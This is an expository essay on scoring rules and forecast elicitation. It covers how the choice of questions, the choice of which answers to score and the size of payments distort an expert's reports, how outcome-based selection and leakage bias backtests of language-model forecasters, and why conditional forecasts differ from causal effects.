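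Random selection also weakens the incentive. Previously, reporting 2 per cent when he believed 29 lowered the expert's expected score by 0.073. If the auditor draws only one of roughly 1,400 answers to score, the same lie lowers it by about 0.00005. She can multiply the payment by 1,400 to make up for this, or accept that he may not think very hard about any one supplier.

A related design collects a full set of responses before revealing which scenario is real. Bardsley (2001), in *Control Without Deception*, studied how people in a public-good experiment respond to others' contributions, without lying to them about those contributions. He mixed the real situation with fictitious ones and told his subjects so. Because any scenario might be the real one, the subjects had reason to take each seriously. They behaved much like the subjects in an earlier experiment by Weimann that used deception.

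This design elicits what people would do if a scenario were real, which is what Bardsley wanted to know. It would not give the auditor her expert's question-independent belief. If she mixed one real supplier's file with nine invented ones and paid him only for his answer about the real one, he would answer each file as if she had picked it for a reason, and she would get 29 per cent again.

Experts may also misreport early on to get more profitable questions later, if later questions depend on earlier answers, as they do in an adaptive experiment. The Prince method for measuring preferences (Johnson, Baillon and colleagues, 2021) rules this out. Before answering anything, the subject picks a sealed envelope containing the question that will count, so her answers can't change it. The auditor could use sealed envelopes to show that she chose the scored question before seeing any answers, but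 the envelopes would hide her suspicions only if chance decided which one counted.

### When the principal already knows something

These procedures ask a principal to act as if she knew less than she does, and she may not want to. Myerson (1983), in *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*, calls this a dilemma. She can conceal her information only if her choice of procedure doesn't depend on it, but her information may affect which procedure she prefers. (A mechanism, in this literature, is any set of rules for who reports what and what follows.)

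Myerson's solution is the inscrutability principle. Suppose the auditor would ask about supplier A if she suspected A, and about supplier B otherwise. The expert could then infer from the question whom she suspects. To avoid this, she can ask for sealed answers about both suppliers whatever she suspects, privately open the one she needs, and toss a coin to decide which answer to pay for. Her suspicion still determines which answer she reads, but the expert has already given both answers by then.

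Mylovanov and Tröger (2025), in *Neo-Optimum*, explain why this works in general. A principal might propose different mechanisms depending on what she knows. Instead, she can always propose one grand mechanism that combines them all and lets her choose among them in private. She can still choose the rules she would have proposed openly, so she loses nothing, and her proposal reveals nothing. The expert may still learn something later if the rules require it. For example, if he needs a week of research to answer a question about one supplier, the auditor may not be able to pay him to research both, and she will then have to tell him which one to look into.

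A principal who hides her information when proposing terms is still tempted to use it. In an example that Mylovanov and Tröger adapt from Michael Spence's model of the job market, the principal is a worker who knows how productive she is and proposes terms to an employer. Suppose workers are worth either 1 or 2 to the employer, and 40 per cent are worth 2. A worker can show that she is worth 2 by taking on an unproductive task that costs less productive workers twice as much as it costs her. If she does just enough of it to deter them from imitating her, she earns a wage of 2 at a cost of 0.5, which leaves her with 1.5. Less productive workers get 1. If nobody did the task, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.4.

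A worker who knows she is worth 2 prefers 1.5 to 1.4, so she proposes the task. The average payoff across both kinds of worker is then only 1.2, so someone who could sign a contract before learning her own productivity would choose the flat wage and expect 1.4. The auditor has a similar reason to commit early. Once she has a strong suspicion, waiting for a random draw looks foolish and she will want to ask at once. The expert knows this, so he infers something from which questions she asks and which she doesn't. If she commits to a random draw before she has any suspicions, she loses some useful questions but gets answers she can interpret.

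Committing early sometimes gains the principal nothing. Mylovanov and Tröger, in an earlier paper with the same main title as Myerson's, show that in some settings an informed principal can still get the contract she would have chosen before learning anything. Their result requires transferable utility, which roughly means that the two sides can pay each other in money. It also requires independent private values, which means that what the principal knows doesn't directly affect the other side's payoff. A seller's private cost of supplying a good meets this second condition, but the auditor's information doesn't, because it bears on whether there was fraud, which affects the expert's pay.

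She could also send her question before she opens a supplier's file, so that nothing in the file can influence her choice. Clark and Li (2024), in *Mechanism Design with Endogenous Principal Learning*, study principals who commit in advance to both the rules and how they will gather information. Afterwards, the principal still chooses what to report, as the agent does, so good rules must account for her incentives too.

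### If the expert doubts the commitment

Even a small doubt about the procedure can undo much of its benefit. Suppose the auditor announces a random draw of 500 suppliers. The expert thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she cheated by including the 414 suppliers she would have asked about anyway and drawing only the other 86 at random. About 24 per cent of the suppliers on a rigged list would be fraudulent, compared with 2 per cent on an honest one. Both lists have 500 names, so he cannot tell them apart by length. He therefore puts the probability that each supplier is fraudulent at 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 24, or about 4.2 per cent, which is more than double what he would say if he trusted the draw.

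An auditor can reduce doubt about whether her draw was random by letting someone else make it, or by announcing in advance that she will use the numbers from a public lottery. A reputation for honesty also helps. Economists avoid lying to experimental subjects partly because, as Bardsley notes, it may leave fewer people willing to believe them. In a large survey of experimental economists, *What is considered deception in experimental economics?* (Charness, Samek and van de Ven, 2021) found a consensus against giving subjects false information, but less agreement about omissions and misleading statements. An auditor would be making that kind of omission if she truthfully said that she had drawn the names at random, but left out that she had drawn three times and kept the list she liked best. A misleading announcement might not work for long on an AI expert that learns from how past questions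 turned out.

### What the size of the payment reveals

Paying more for the answers that matter most can reveal as much as choosing which questions to ask, even though multiplying a strictly proper score by ten leaves it strictly proper. Suppose the auditor asks about all 10,000 suppliers but offers ten times the usual rate for 60 per cent of the fraudulent ones and 3 per cent of the honest ones. The rate now gives the expert the information that the choice of questions used to give. An expert reporting honestly will therefore put the probability of fraud at 29 per cent where the rate is high and 0.8 per cent where it is normal.

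*Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2003) analyses how a reward can reveal what the person offering it knows. In its main model, a principal knows how unpleasant a task is, while the agent has only a rough impression. She offers him a bonus for success. If she knows the task is unpleasant, she worries that he has a bad impression of it, so she tends to offer more. He understands this, so a larger bonus lowers his opinion of the task. The larger bonus still makes him more likely to do the work now, since otherwise she would save money by offering the smaller one. But his lower opinion can outlast the bonus and make him less willing to do similar work later.

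In another version, the principal knows whether the agent is able or less able. In the equilibrium that Bénabou and Tirole single out, she never offers a bonus to an able agent and sometimes withholds it from a less able one too. An agent who is offered a bonus therefore learns that he is less able, while not being offered one is only mildly good news. By sometimes withholding a bonus she would like to offer, the principal reveals less of what she knows.

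They cite a survey by Frey and Oberholzer-Gee in Swiss cantons where the government was considering a nuclear waste repository. Respondents' support for having it in their own community fell by half when the government offered compensation. People may have taken the offer as a sign that the site was dangerous, which would fit the model, but they may just have resented what looked like a bribe.

In this model, a reward lowers an agent's opinion only if the principal knows something he doesn't and is more inclined to offer the reward when the news is bad. If she is more inclined to offer it when the news is good, it raises his opinion. The direction matters less for the auditor, because any link between payment size and fraud will change the expert's answer. The auditor may have good reason to pay more for some answers, since higher stakes make research more worthwhile for the expert. If she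 wants more careful work on one supplier without revealing which, she has to raise the stakes for the whole list or choose at random which questions carry the higher rate.

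## Deciding which answers are scored, and building a test set

A principal can choose her questions well and still get distorted answers because of how she decides which answers to score. Suppose the auditor asks her expert how likely each supplier is to miss a delivery in the coming year. She always learns of a missed delivery, so she scores every forecast about a supplier that missed one. Confirming that a supplier delivered everything on time takes work, so she does it for only one in ten of the others. If the expert thinks a supplier has a 10 per cent chance of missing a delivery, he maximises his expected score by reporting about 53 per cent.

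### The best report when scoring depends on the outcome

Let w1 be the probability that the auditor scores a forecast if the event happens, and w0 the probability that she scores it if the event doesn't happen. An expert who believes p and reports r expects a Brier loss of

p·w1·(1 − r)² + (1 − p)·w0·r².

This is smallest when p·w1·(1 − r) = (1 − p)·w0·r, which gives

r = p·w1 / (p·w1 + (1 − p)·w0).

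Here p is 0.1, w1 is 1 and w0 is 0.1, so r = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.09), or about 0.53.

The formula is Bayes' rule for the probability that the event happens, given that the auditor scores the forecast. Every strictly proper rule leads to the same report, because the expert's answer affects his pay only in the cases she scores. The odds he reports go up by a factor of w1/w0, just as a question raised his odds by the ratio of the two probabilities of asking. But he has the question when he answers, and he would be right to use it as evidence. The auditor decides what to score afterwards, so he can't learn anything about the supplier from her decision before he answers. He reports 53 per cent while still believing 10 per cent, and anyone who acts on his report will be misled.

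Of 1,000 suppliers like this one, 100 miss a delivery. The auditor scores the forecasts for all 100 of them and for 90 of the other 900. If an expert honestly said 10 per cent each time, 53 per cent of his scored cases would still be missed deliveries. His average loss would be 0.43, against 0.25 for a colleague who always said 53 per cent. An AI trained on the scored cases would learn to say 53 per cent without any intention to deceive.

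### The forecaster's dilemma

If the principal never scores a forecast when the event doesn't happen, w0 is zero and the best report is 100 per cent, whatever the expert believes. The public often judges forecasters roughly this way, looking back at their forecasts only after a disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people in 2009. An Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison in 2012 for failing to warn the public, and the scientists were acquitted only in 2015. The forecaster's dilemma is that always predicting a catastrophe becomes a worthwhile strategy if people check forecasts only after catastrophes.

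They demonstrate this with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. Each outcome is the sum of a part that a skilled forecaster can see and a larger part that nobody can. The "perfect" forecaster knows the visible part and uses it as well as possible. The "unconditional" forecaster knows only the long-run distribution. The "extremist" also knows the visible part but adds 2.5 to every forecast, which is 2.5 times the standard deviation of the outcomes. Lower scores are better. The last column uses one of the repairs described below.

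| Forecaster | Squared error, all outcomes | Squared error, highest 5% of outcomes | Threshold-weighted score, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest 5 per cent of outcomes. When outcomes are more predictable, with the visible part accounting for most of the variation, the perfect forecaster is best on the extremes as well. Selecting by outcome therefore does most harm when outcomes are hard to predict, as with earthquakes and financial crises.

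Selecting answers by their forecasts doesn't cause this problem when the aim is to check calibration, which is how closely reported probabilities match actual frequencies. The reliability part of the Brier loss measures calibration.

Giving some outcomes more weight has the same effect as leaving others out. Lerch and colleagues credit the general proof to Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*. Take a proper score S and multiply it by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y. An expert whose beliefs have density g(y) then expects

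∫ w(y)·g(y)·S(F, y) dy

from reporting the distribution F. Apart from a constant factor, this is what someone with beliefs proportional to w(y)·g(y) would expect under the original score. Because that score is proper, the best report is w(y)·g(y), rescaled so that it adds up to 1. This differs from g(y) unless the weight is constant over the outcomes he considers possible.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) proves the same for single-number forecasts. Suppose an analyst thinks a loss will be either £10 million or £20 million, with equal probability, and her employer weights squared errors by the size of the loss. Her best forecast is £16.7 million, although her mean estimate of the loss is £15 million.

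### Scoring rules that undo the selection

If the auditor knows w1 and w0, she can divide each score by the probability that she would have scored it. She counts each missed delivery once and each confirmed on-time supplier ten times, so her 190 scored forecasts carry the weight of the original 1,000. The expert's expected loss becomes

p·w1·(1 − r)²/w1 + (1 − p)·w0·r²/w0 = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²,

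which is the ordinary Brier loss, and honesty is again his best policy. A similar correction is available when a principal's choice of action determines which forecasts she can score.

The correction works only if w0 is above zero, because no multiplier can make up for cases she never checks, and if she uses the true probabilities of checking. If she believes she checks one on-time supplier in ten but really checks one in twenty, the expert's odds still double and his best report is 18 per cent. If she checks only one in a thousand, each confirmed supplier counts a thousand times, so a handful of cases will determine the average.

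A principal who cares most about extreme outcomes can use a weighted version of the continuous ranked probability score. A forecast distribution for tomorrow's rainfall implies a probability that the total will be at most 5 mm, at most 20 mm, and so on for every threshold. The original score adds up the Brier losses on all these yes-or-no questions. Gneiting and Ranjan weight the thresholds instead of the outcomes, so the principal can count, say, only those above 20 mm. She still scores every day, so a forecaster who always predicts a flood loses heavily on dry days. The last column of the table shows that the extremist is back in last place under this rule.

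Another family of rules uses censoring. In the version Diks and colleagues proposed, the forecaster receives the usual logarithmic score if the outcome falls in the region of interest. If it falls outside, the rule scores only the total probability she gave to outcomes outside the region. The working paper *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* extends the idea to other scoring rules.

These rules keep forecasters honest, but they don't necessarily make it easier to tell good forecasters from bad ones. In the table, the perfect and unconditional forecasters' scores differ by only 0.001. When Lerch and colleagues simulated statistical tests comparing a correct forecast with a flawed one, the plain logarithmic score did at least as well as the weighted rules, and far better when the region of interest was the extreme tail. The working paper on censoring does report an advantage for tests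 that compare forecasts within a region. A principal with little data might reasonably start with an unweighted score.

Point forecasts have the same weakness. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) shows this with the example of a weather agency that wants to know whether its costly System B forecasts heavy rain better than its cheap System A. System B receives A's forecast before issuing its own.

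If the agency scores only hours with at least 20 mm of rain, B's developers should always forecast the average for such hours, whatever the conditions. If it scores only hours when either system forecast at least 20 mm, they should sometimes forecast 20 mm just to get an hour scored, when they expect 20 to be closer than A's forecast to the actual rainfall. If it scores only hours when A forecast at least 20 mm, B's developers can't influence which hours are scored, but A's developers could keep their forecasts just below 20 mm so that the comparison never takes place.

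Taggart instead splits the squared error into two parts, one for low rainfall and one for high, each of which rewards an honest average. For a forecast x, an outcome y and a threshold a, the high part is

(y − a)²·[y ≥ a] − (x − a)²·[x ≥ a] − 2(y − x)(x − a)·[x ≥ a],

where a square bracket equals 1 if the condition in it is true and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 20 mm, forecasting 10 when 30 falls costs 100. Forecasting 25 when 10 falls costs 125, so false alarms are expensive too. Forecasting 10 when 12 falls costs nothing, because neither number reaches the threshold.

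### Questions that could only have resolved one way

Developers of AI forecasters rarely want to wait years to find out how good their systems are, so they run backtests, in which a model answers questions about the past using only information from before some earlier date. The person assembling the questions already has access to the answers and can easily select questions by outcome without noticing.

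Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, illustrate the problem with a visitor from 2035 who asks whether anyone will find alien life before 2040. The visitor can already grade the answer only if it is yes. The question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" has the same problem in a set of questions that had resolved by January 2024. Nobody could have confirmed a "no" by then, so w0 is zero and the best report is 100 per cent.

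They found that at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early like this, and that at least 10 per cent of those in a dataset by Tao and colleagues were trivial for anyone who knew that they had resolved by August 2024. The leak can also reveal that the answer is no. A backtest run in 2025 could include a question about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have reached that age only in 2026, so if the question had already resolved, the answer had to be no.

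A few such questions can distort the record of human forecasters too. In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) collected forecasts on 2,018 resolved events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The deadlines for 35 of these had not yet passed, so they could be in the data only because the events had already happened. Including these 35 raised the observed frequency of events, for the same forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points, which makes forecasters seem to underestimate how often events happen.

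The fix is to score a question only after its scheduled deadline, even if its answer is known earlier. That can mean a long wait. The US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts for California in 2008, and nobody can grade them fairly until 2038. Lehmann recommends asking for a probability for each year instead, so that a principal can grade each year once it is over.

### Questions written from the news

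Developers also use language models to turn news articles into questions that someone could have asked before the article appeared. News mostly reports things that happened, so yes-or-no questions written this way tend to have the answer "yes". One question in a dataset by Dai and colleagues is whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. A forecaster asked this in October would put the probability close to zero, unless they knew how the question came about. Then they would say yes, because nobody would have written the question if a body hadn't been found there.

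Paleka and colleagues tested how well a model could predict answers using such clues. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model released in 2021, on earlier questions and tested it on later ones, without giving it any news. On the Dai dataset, it scored over 80 per cent on yes-or-no questions, where always giving the same answer would have scored 50, and up to 80 per cent on questions with four options, where guessing gives 25. When they rebuilt the dataset with a newer model and better instructions, DeBERTa still got 55 per cent of the four-option questions right. It scored only 55 per cent on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and 59 per cent on those from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money.

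Adding copies of the questions, altered so that they resolve the other way, reduces the excess of yes answers but doesn't make the questions natural. Paleka and colleagues estimate, by subjective judgement, that over 90 per cent of the Dai dataset is too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand.

Other questions are missing altogether. If a company closed in early 2025, a forecaster in 2024 could sensibly have been asked about its third-quarter 2025 revenue, and the right answer would have been zero. But hardly anyone writes about a closed company's quarterly revenue, so a set built from later news is unlikely to include the question. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) treats this as survivorship bias, which makes a forecaster's results look better than they should.

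### What the benchmarks of 2026 do about it

A backtest can also leak answers through the model's training data or its search results. These leaks need different fixes, and a benchmark with neither leak can still have a badly selected set of questions.

The usual check for leakage through training data is whether a model does better on events from before its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, applied a similar check to five leading models, using only questions that resolved after their cutoffs. Four of the five failed, although none could have memorised an answer. Models know more about the period close to their cutoff, so they do better on earlier questions even without leakage. To measure leakage, an evaluator needs outside information, such as a sudden change in accuracy at a known cutoff or a comparable model that can't have seen the answers.

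To stop models from finding outcomes through search, several benchmarks have replaced the live web with dated archives. In *HINDCAST*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) let models read only Reddit posts written before the forecast date, but they chose their questions by looking at the outcomes. They started with 3,427 resolved markets from Polymarket, a prediction market, and kept those for which the archive held strong evidence. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) objects that this evidence had to support the side that later won, so the set favours questions that the archive already answers. Cases where Reddit users were confidently wrong were probably left out. This selection may partly explain HINDCAST's main finding, that searching the archive improved the Brier scores of eight models out of nine.

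HINDCAST also balances its outcomes. In the original pool, 83 per cent of markets resolved "no", while the final set has 106 yes and 110 no. If only the outcome had affected selection, a yes market would have been 4.8 times as likely to be included as a no market. A model that estimated a 10 per cent chance of yes would then get its best expected score by reporting about 35 per cent. Balancing stops a model from scoring well by always predicting no, but it also penalises a model for using accurate base rates. Reweighting the scores to match the original pool would fix this.

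Selection by outcome can be harder to spot in a long series of filters. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pairs Polymarket events with an archive of 18.8 million dated news articles. It drops as too easy any event for which the market gave the eventual outcome an average probability above roughly 95 per cent. The filter therefore removes an event that the market priced at 97 per cent throughout if it happened, but keeps it if it didn't. A model that trusted the market on such events would score badly on those left in the test set, although it would have been right about almost all of them before filtering.

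Another filter in Forecast-Dojo requires enough trading on the option that eventually won. For events with several options, this tends to remove surprise winners that few people had bet on. The two filters have opposite effects, and nobody can tell from the final scores which effect is larger. Applying the same thresholds to the favourite at the time of the forecast, or to trading across all the options, would be safer.

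*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) used a filter to catch leaked answers. It flagged the 154 questions, out of 568, that all three tested models answered correctly with extreme confidence. Some of those answers may have leaked, but some of the questions must have been easy. The filter would have kept a question that all three models got wrong with extreme confidence, so it makes good models look worse than they are. The paper's main results were qualitatively the same with and without the flagged questions.

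Open-ended questions avoid some of the problems with writing questions from news articles. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) has a language model write questions whose answer is a short name or place taken word for word from an article. Asking who will win an award doesn't reveal the winner, as long as the wording contains no hints. According to *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, over 40 per cent of the questions selected by this method contained the answer until its developers edited them.

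Editing the wording of questions doesn't change which events are in the set. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) used a refined version of the method to write 330 questions from Al Jazeera articles, and gave models a sealed archive of earlier news. It reports that one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, often lost points by giving some probability to answers such as "no new appointment". That might be a sensible forecast in October, with no article to go by, but it will hardly ever be right in a test set written from articles that report appointments. A model could learn to stop making such forecasts, which would raise its benchmark score but make it perform worse in use.

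### Which events get a market at all

Questions taken from prediction markets were written before their answers were known, but someone still chose which markets to open. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (Adegbenro, 2026) examined 6,047 contracts about Africa and Latin America on Polymarket and Kalshi. Between January 2022 and November 2025, the platforms listed 292 contracts on the Africa Cup of Nations, a football tournament, with about $54.4 million in trades. They listed four on the civil war in Sudan, with about $41,000 in trades.

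Adegbenro's explanation is that platforms prefer events that are easy to settle, with a fixed date, a standard form and an official result. To test this, Adegbenro listed 131 elections, referendums, coups and other civic events before checking which had markets. Events in the easiest third to settle were 10.1 percentage points more likely to have one than those in the hardest third. This was half the margin Adegbenro had set in advance, and the estimated effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), so Adegbenro reports the test as failed.

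Among listed contracts, those that were harder to settle attracted more trading, as had also been predicted in advance. A platform will list a vague or disputed event only if many people want to bet on it, as they did on American military action in Venezuela. The hard-to-settle events in a set of market questions are therefore unusually famous, and a model can probably find much more written about them than about a typical conflict.

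Platforms choose which questions to list before the outcomes are known, so this kind of selection doesn't by itself reward false reports. But it does limit what can be concluded from a good score, because a model could rank first on Polymarket questions, many of which are about sport and cryptocurrency prices, and still be bad at forecasting civil wars.

On Manifold, users can open markets about anything, including themselves. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied 6,150 markets in which people asked whether they would do something, such as finish a thesis draft by Friday. The answer was yes 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points for markets about outside events. A forecaster tested mainly on such personal markets could beat the crowd just by being slightly more pessimistic about people's plans.

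Some markets never resolve to yes or no. Chen and colleagues leave out markets that the creator cancelled or settled at a probability between the two, which they must do to compare prices with outcomes. Leaving out cancelled markets can bias the results if cancelling depends on what happened. Suppose 40 of 100 people reach their goals, and a fifth of those who fail cancel their markets out of embarrassment. The remaining 88 markets will show a success rate of 45 per cent instead of 40. Anyone using such data should at least count the cancelled markets and work out how the result would change if all of them had resolved "no".

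### Forecasters who choose their own questions

In most forecasting tournaments, people choose which questions to answer. Suppose a forecaster is 95 per cent sure of her answer on five questions and has no idea about another five. If she is well calibrated, her average Brier loss is 0.149 when she answers all ten and 0.048 when she answers only the easy ones, even though she knows the same amount in both cases.

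But whether people skip questions may also indicate their ability. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, found that good forecasters tend to choose to answer more questions than bad forecasters do. They built a statistical model that uses people's choices of question as well as their forecasts, and concluded that the choices help in estimating ability. If a tournament rewarded people for the number of questions they answered, though, bad forecasters would soon answer more too.

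A simpler solution is to give every unanswered question a fixed score. If the forecaster above is given a loss of 0.25 for each question she skips, the same as for saying 50 per cent, her average loss is 0.149 whether or not she answers the hard questions. FutureSim similarly gives 0 for making no forecast, 1 for a confident correct answer, and −1 for a confident wrong answer. The average covers all 330 questions, so one model that answered only 36.7 per cent of them could not raise its score by picking the easy ones. Making no forecast scores the same as giving every answer zero probability, and Goel and colleagues prove that the rule as a whole is proper.

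### A checklist for a test set

Every possible answer must be gradable on the day of the test. For each question, the principal can check whether it would still be in her set, and whether she could still mark it, if the event had gone the other way. If not, she should remove it, however clear the actual answer is. She should also drop questions with vague rules before she knows how they turned out. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) excluded a market whose result depended on which of several plausible AI leaderboards the operator picked, since they could give different answers on the same day.

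Grading errors also matter, because a scoring rule rewards predicting the grade. If graders mark 2 per cent of answers wrongly, an expert who is certain that an event won't happen does best to report a probability of 2 per cent. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1 to 5 per cent for questions resolved by an automated search. Grading errors matter most under the logarithmic score, where one wrongly marked answer can lower a confident forecaster's score by more than hundreds of other answers raise it.

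The principal also needs to find out how well the answers can be predicted from the questions alone. The best test is a weak model trained on older questions from the same source, like the DeBERTa classifier, which has too little knowledge of the world to forecast anything. A strong model answering without search is less useful, because it may do well through real knowledge. Even the weak model can score above chance without a leak, since some kinds of event are more common than others. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tested models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, compares them with a forecaster that uses only the base rate. If the weak model does much better than such a forecaster, the wording or selection of the questions is probably revealing answers.

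Finally, she should fix the sampling frame, the full list of events from which she will draw her questions, before she sees any outcomes. Adegbenro's 131 events came from electoral calendars and conflict databases, so an event could be listed whether or not anyone had opened a market on it. She should also set the test dates in advance. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) chose its dates partly to get as many resolved questions as possible, which could favour questions that resolved early.

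If she has to filter the list later, she should use only facts available on the forecast date and publish how many questions each filter removed. Forecast-Dojo does publish these numbers. Its evaluation set shrank from 13,920 events to 230, and the largest proportional cut, from 7,590 to 423, came from the filter on trading in the option that eventually won.

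## Asking what will happen if an action is taken

A principal choosing between actions needs a forecast of what would happen under each one. Suppose the auditor's company can pay a supplier in advance, which would give the supplier cash for materials and make a missed delivery less likely. The auditor wants the probability of a missed delivery if the company pays in advance and if it doesn't. The company will do only one, so she will never find out what would have happened otherwise.

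### Bets that are off unless the condition comes about

The usual approach is to ask for a conditional forecast, a probability for the outcome if some condition holds, and to score it only if the condition comes about. Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, explains this with a bet about a climate treaty. One person stakes $9 that emissions will rise over ten years if the treaty becomes law, and another stakes $1 that they will fall. If the treaty fails, both get their money back. Let A be the event that the treaty becomes law, and let p be the first bettor's probability that emissions will rise if it does. She expects to gain

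P(A)·[p·1 − (1 − p)·9]

dollars, which is zero when p is 0.9. The treaty's chance of passing multiplies the whole expression, so it changes how much a good bet is worth but not which odds are fair.

A proper scoring rule works the same way. If Y is the outcome and p is now the expert's P(Y | A), his expected score for reporting r is

P(A)·[p·S(r, 1) + (1 − p)·S(r, 0)],

and under a strictly proper rule his best report is r = P(Y | A). This holds as long as A has some chance of happening and his report has no effect on whether it does. If A can't happen, he may as well report anything.

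A market can also produce this conditional probability without refunds. The economist Robin Hanson's slides *Conditional Markets* describe two tickets. One pays $1 if the United States moves troops and there is a war, and the other pays $1 if it moves troops, whether or not there is a war. The price of the first divided by the price of the second is the market's probability of war given that the troops move.

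When the auditor chose which forecasts to score based on their outcomes, the expert had reason to misreport. Here she chooses based on whether the condition A occurred, and the expert still does best by reporting honestly. But he expects to earn money only in worlds where A happened, so his forecast describes those worlds, which may differ from the others in ways besides A.

### What the decision gives away

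The auditor wants to know what advance payment does. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, this is P(Y | do(A)), the probability of Y if someone intervenes to make A happen without changing anything that came before it. This probability can be very different from P(Y | A).

Suppose one supplier in five is short of cash. The purchasing department can usually tell which ones are, and it pays them in advance much more often than the others. The expert knows all the figures in this table, but not which suppliers are short of cash.

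| | Short of cash (20%) | Sound (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Company pays in advance | 80% | 10% |
| Missed delivery if paid in advance | 40% | 8% |
| Missed delivery if not | 50% | 10% |

Of 1,000 suppliers, the company pays 240 in advance, and 160 of these are short of cash. About 70 of the 240 (29 per cent) miss a delivery, as do 92 of the other 760 (12 per cent). An expert whose forecasts are void when the condition fails will therefore report 29 per cent with advance payment and 12 per cent without. The rate would be 14.4 per cent if the company paid everyone in advance and 18 per cent if it paid no one in advance. Advance payment helps every kind of supplier, but the conditional forecasts make it appear to more than double the risk of a missed delivery.

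The company's decision is evidence about the supplier, just as the auditor's question about fraud was. Shortage of cash is a confounder here because it causes both the action and the outcome, which makes them correlated regardless of whether one affects the other.

### An election and a nuclear strike

In a 2015 LessWrong post, Anders works through a case where the action has no effect on the outcome in question. Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush are running for president, and voters fear a nuclear strike by North Korea. They set up a market to find out whether electing Clinton would make a strike more likely. A rebel who is unlikely to use nuclear weapons may overthrow Kim Jong-un. Everyone knows that the world is in one of seven equally likely states. Voters could change the winner in any of these states, but this would change nothing else.

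| State | Kim overthrown | Winner without intervention | Strike if Clinton wins | Strike if Bush wins | Strike without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Clinton | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Clinton | No | No | No |
| 3 | No | Bush | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | Bush | No | No | No |
| 5 | Yes | Clinton | No | No | No |
| 6 | Yes | Bush | No | No | No |
| 7 | Yes | Bush | No | No | No |

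If voters make Clinton win regardless of the state, there is a strike in states 1 and 3, so P(strike | do(Clinton)) is 2/7. P(strike | do(Bush)) is also 2/7, because there is a strike in the same two states if voters make Bush win.

Without an intervention, Clinton wins in states 1, 2 and 5, and a strike occurs in one of these, so P(strike | Clinton) is 1/3. Bush wins in states 3, 4, 6 and 7, and a strike occurs in one of these, so P(strike | Bush) is 1/4. A voter who mistook this difference for an effect of who wins would choose Bush to make a strike less likely, but that choice would not change the chance of a strike. The two probabilities differ because Clinton wins half the time if Kim stays in power, but only a third of the time if he falls.

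In Anders's market, each contract pays $100 if a particular combination of winner and outcome occurs. A contract on "Clinton wins and there is a strike" trades at $14.30, and one on "Clinton wins and there is no strike" at $28.60. The first price is a third of the total, so the implied probability of a strike given that Clinton wins is 1/3. Anders once argued that calling off the bets if the other candidate wins would solve the problem, until another forum member pointed out that it wouldn't. A trader who sold such bets at the causal probability of 2/7 would collect about 29 cents per dollar of potential payout, but would expect to pay out about 33 cents if Clinton won.

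The traders all know that the election doesn't affect the risk. Better-informed traders wouldn't help, because the contracts don't pay them for predicting the election's effect.

### Conditional questions on forecasting sites

Conditional questions are now common on forecasting sites. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) describes a format in which forecasters answer one question twice, first assuming that another event happens and then assuming that it doesn't. Metaculus scores only the answer whose condition is met. In its example, forecasters put the chance of Alphabet's market value falling below $1 trillion at 56 per cent if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5 per cent market share, and at 44 per cent if it didn't. Metaculus suggests that a pair may be interesting because one event causes the other, or because a third factor drives both. A reader who wants to know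 the effect of the event in the condition has to work out which kind of pair it is.

Dynomight gives a harder case from 2022. A play-money market put the chance of a nuclear launch that year at 18 per cent if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and other prices implied 5.4 per cent if it didn't. The obvious explanation is that enforcing the zone could lead to clashes between NATO and Russian aircraft. The prices also fit a second explanation, which is that declaring the zone might show that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and so more likely to do other dangerous things.

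Some people read such prices as advice. According to *How I Learned To Stop Trusting Prediction Markets and Love the Arbitrage*, the commentator Matt Yglesias cited a market on Kamala Harris's chance of winning with each possible running mate to argue that she should spend more time courting Republicans opposed to Trump. A high conditional price for a moderate running mate might mean that moderates win votes, or that Harris would choose one only if her campaign was already going well.

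A good track record wouldn't settle which reading is right. Metaculus ran a tournament of conditional pairs, the *Conditional Cup*, from October 2023 to December 2024. Scores in such a tournament can show whether forecasters estimate P(Y | A) well, but even if forecasters were perfectly calibrated on every pair, the difference between their two answers could still be a poor guide to A's effect on Y.

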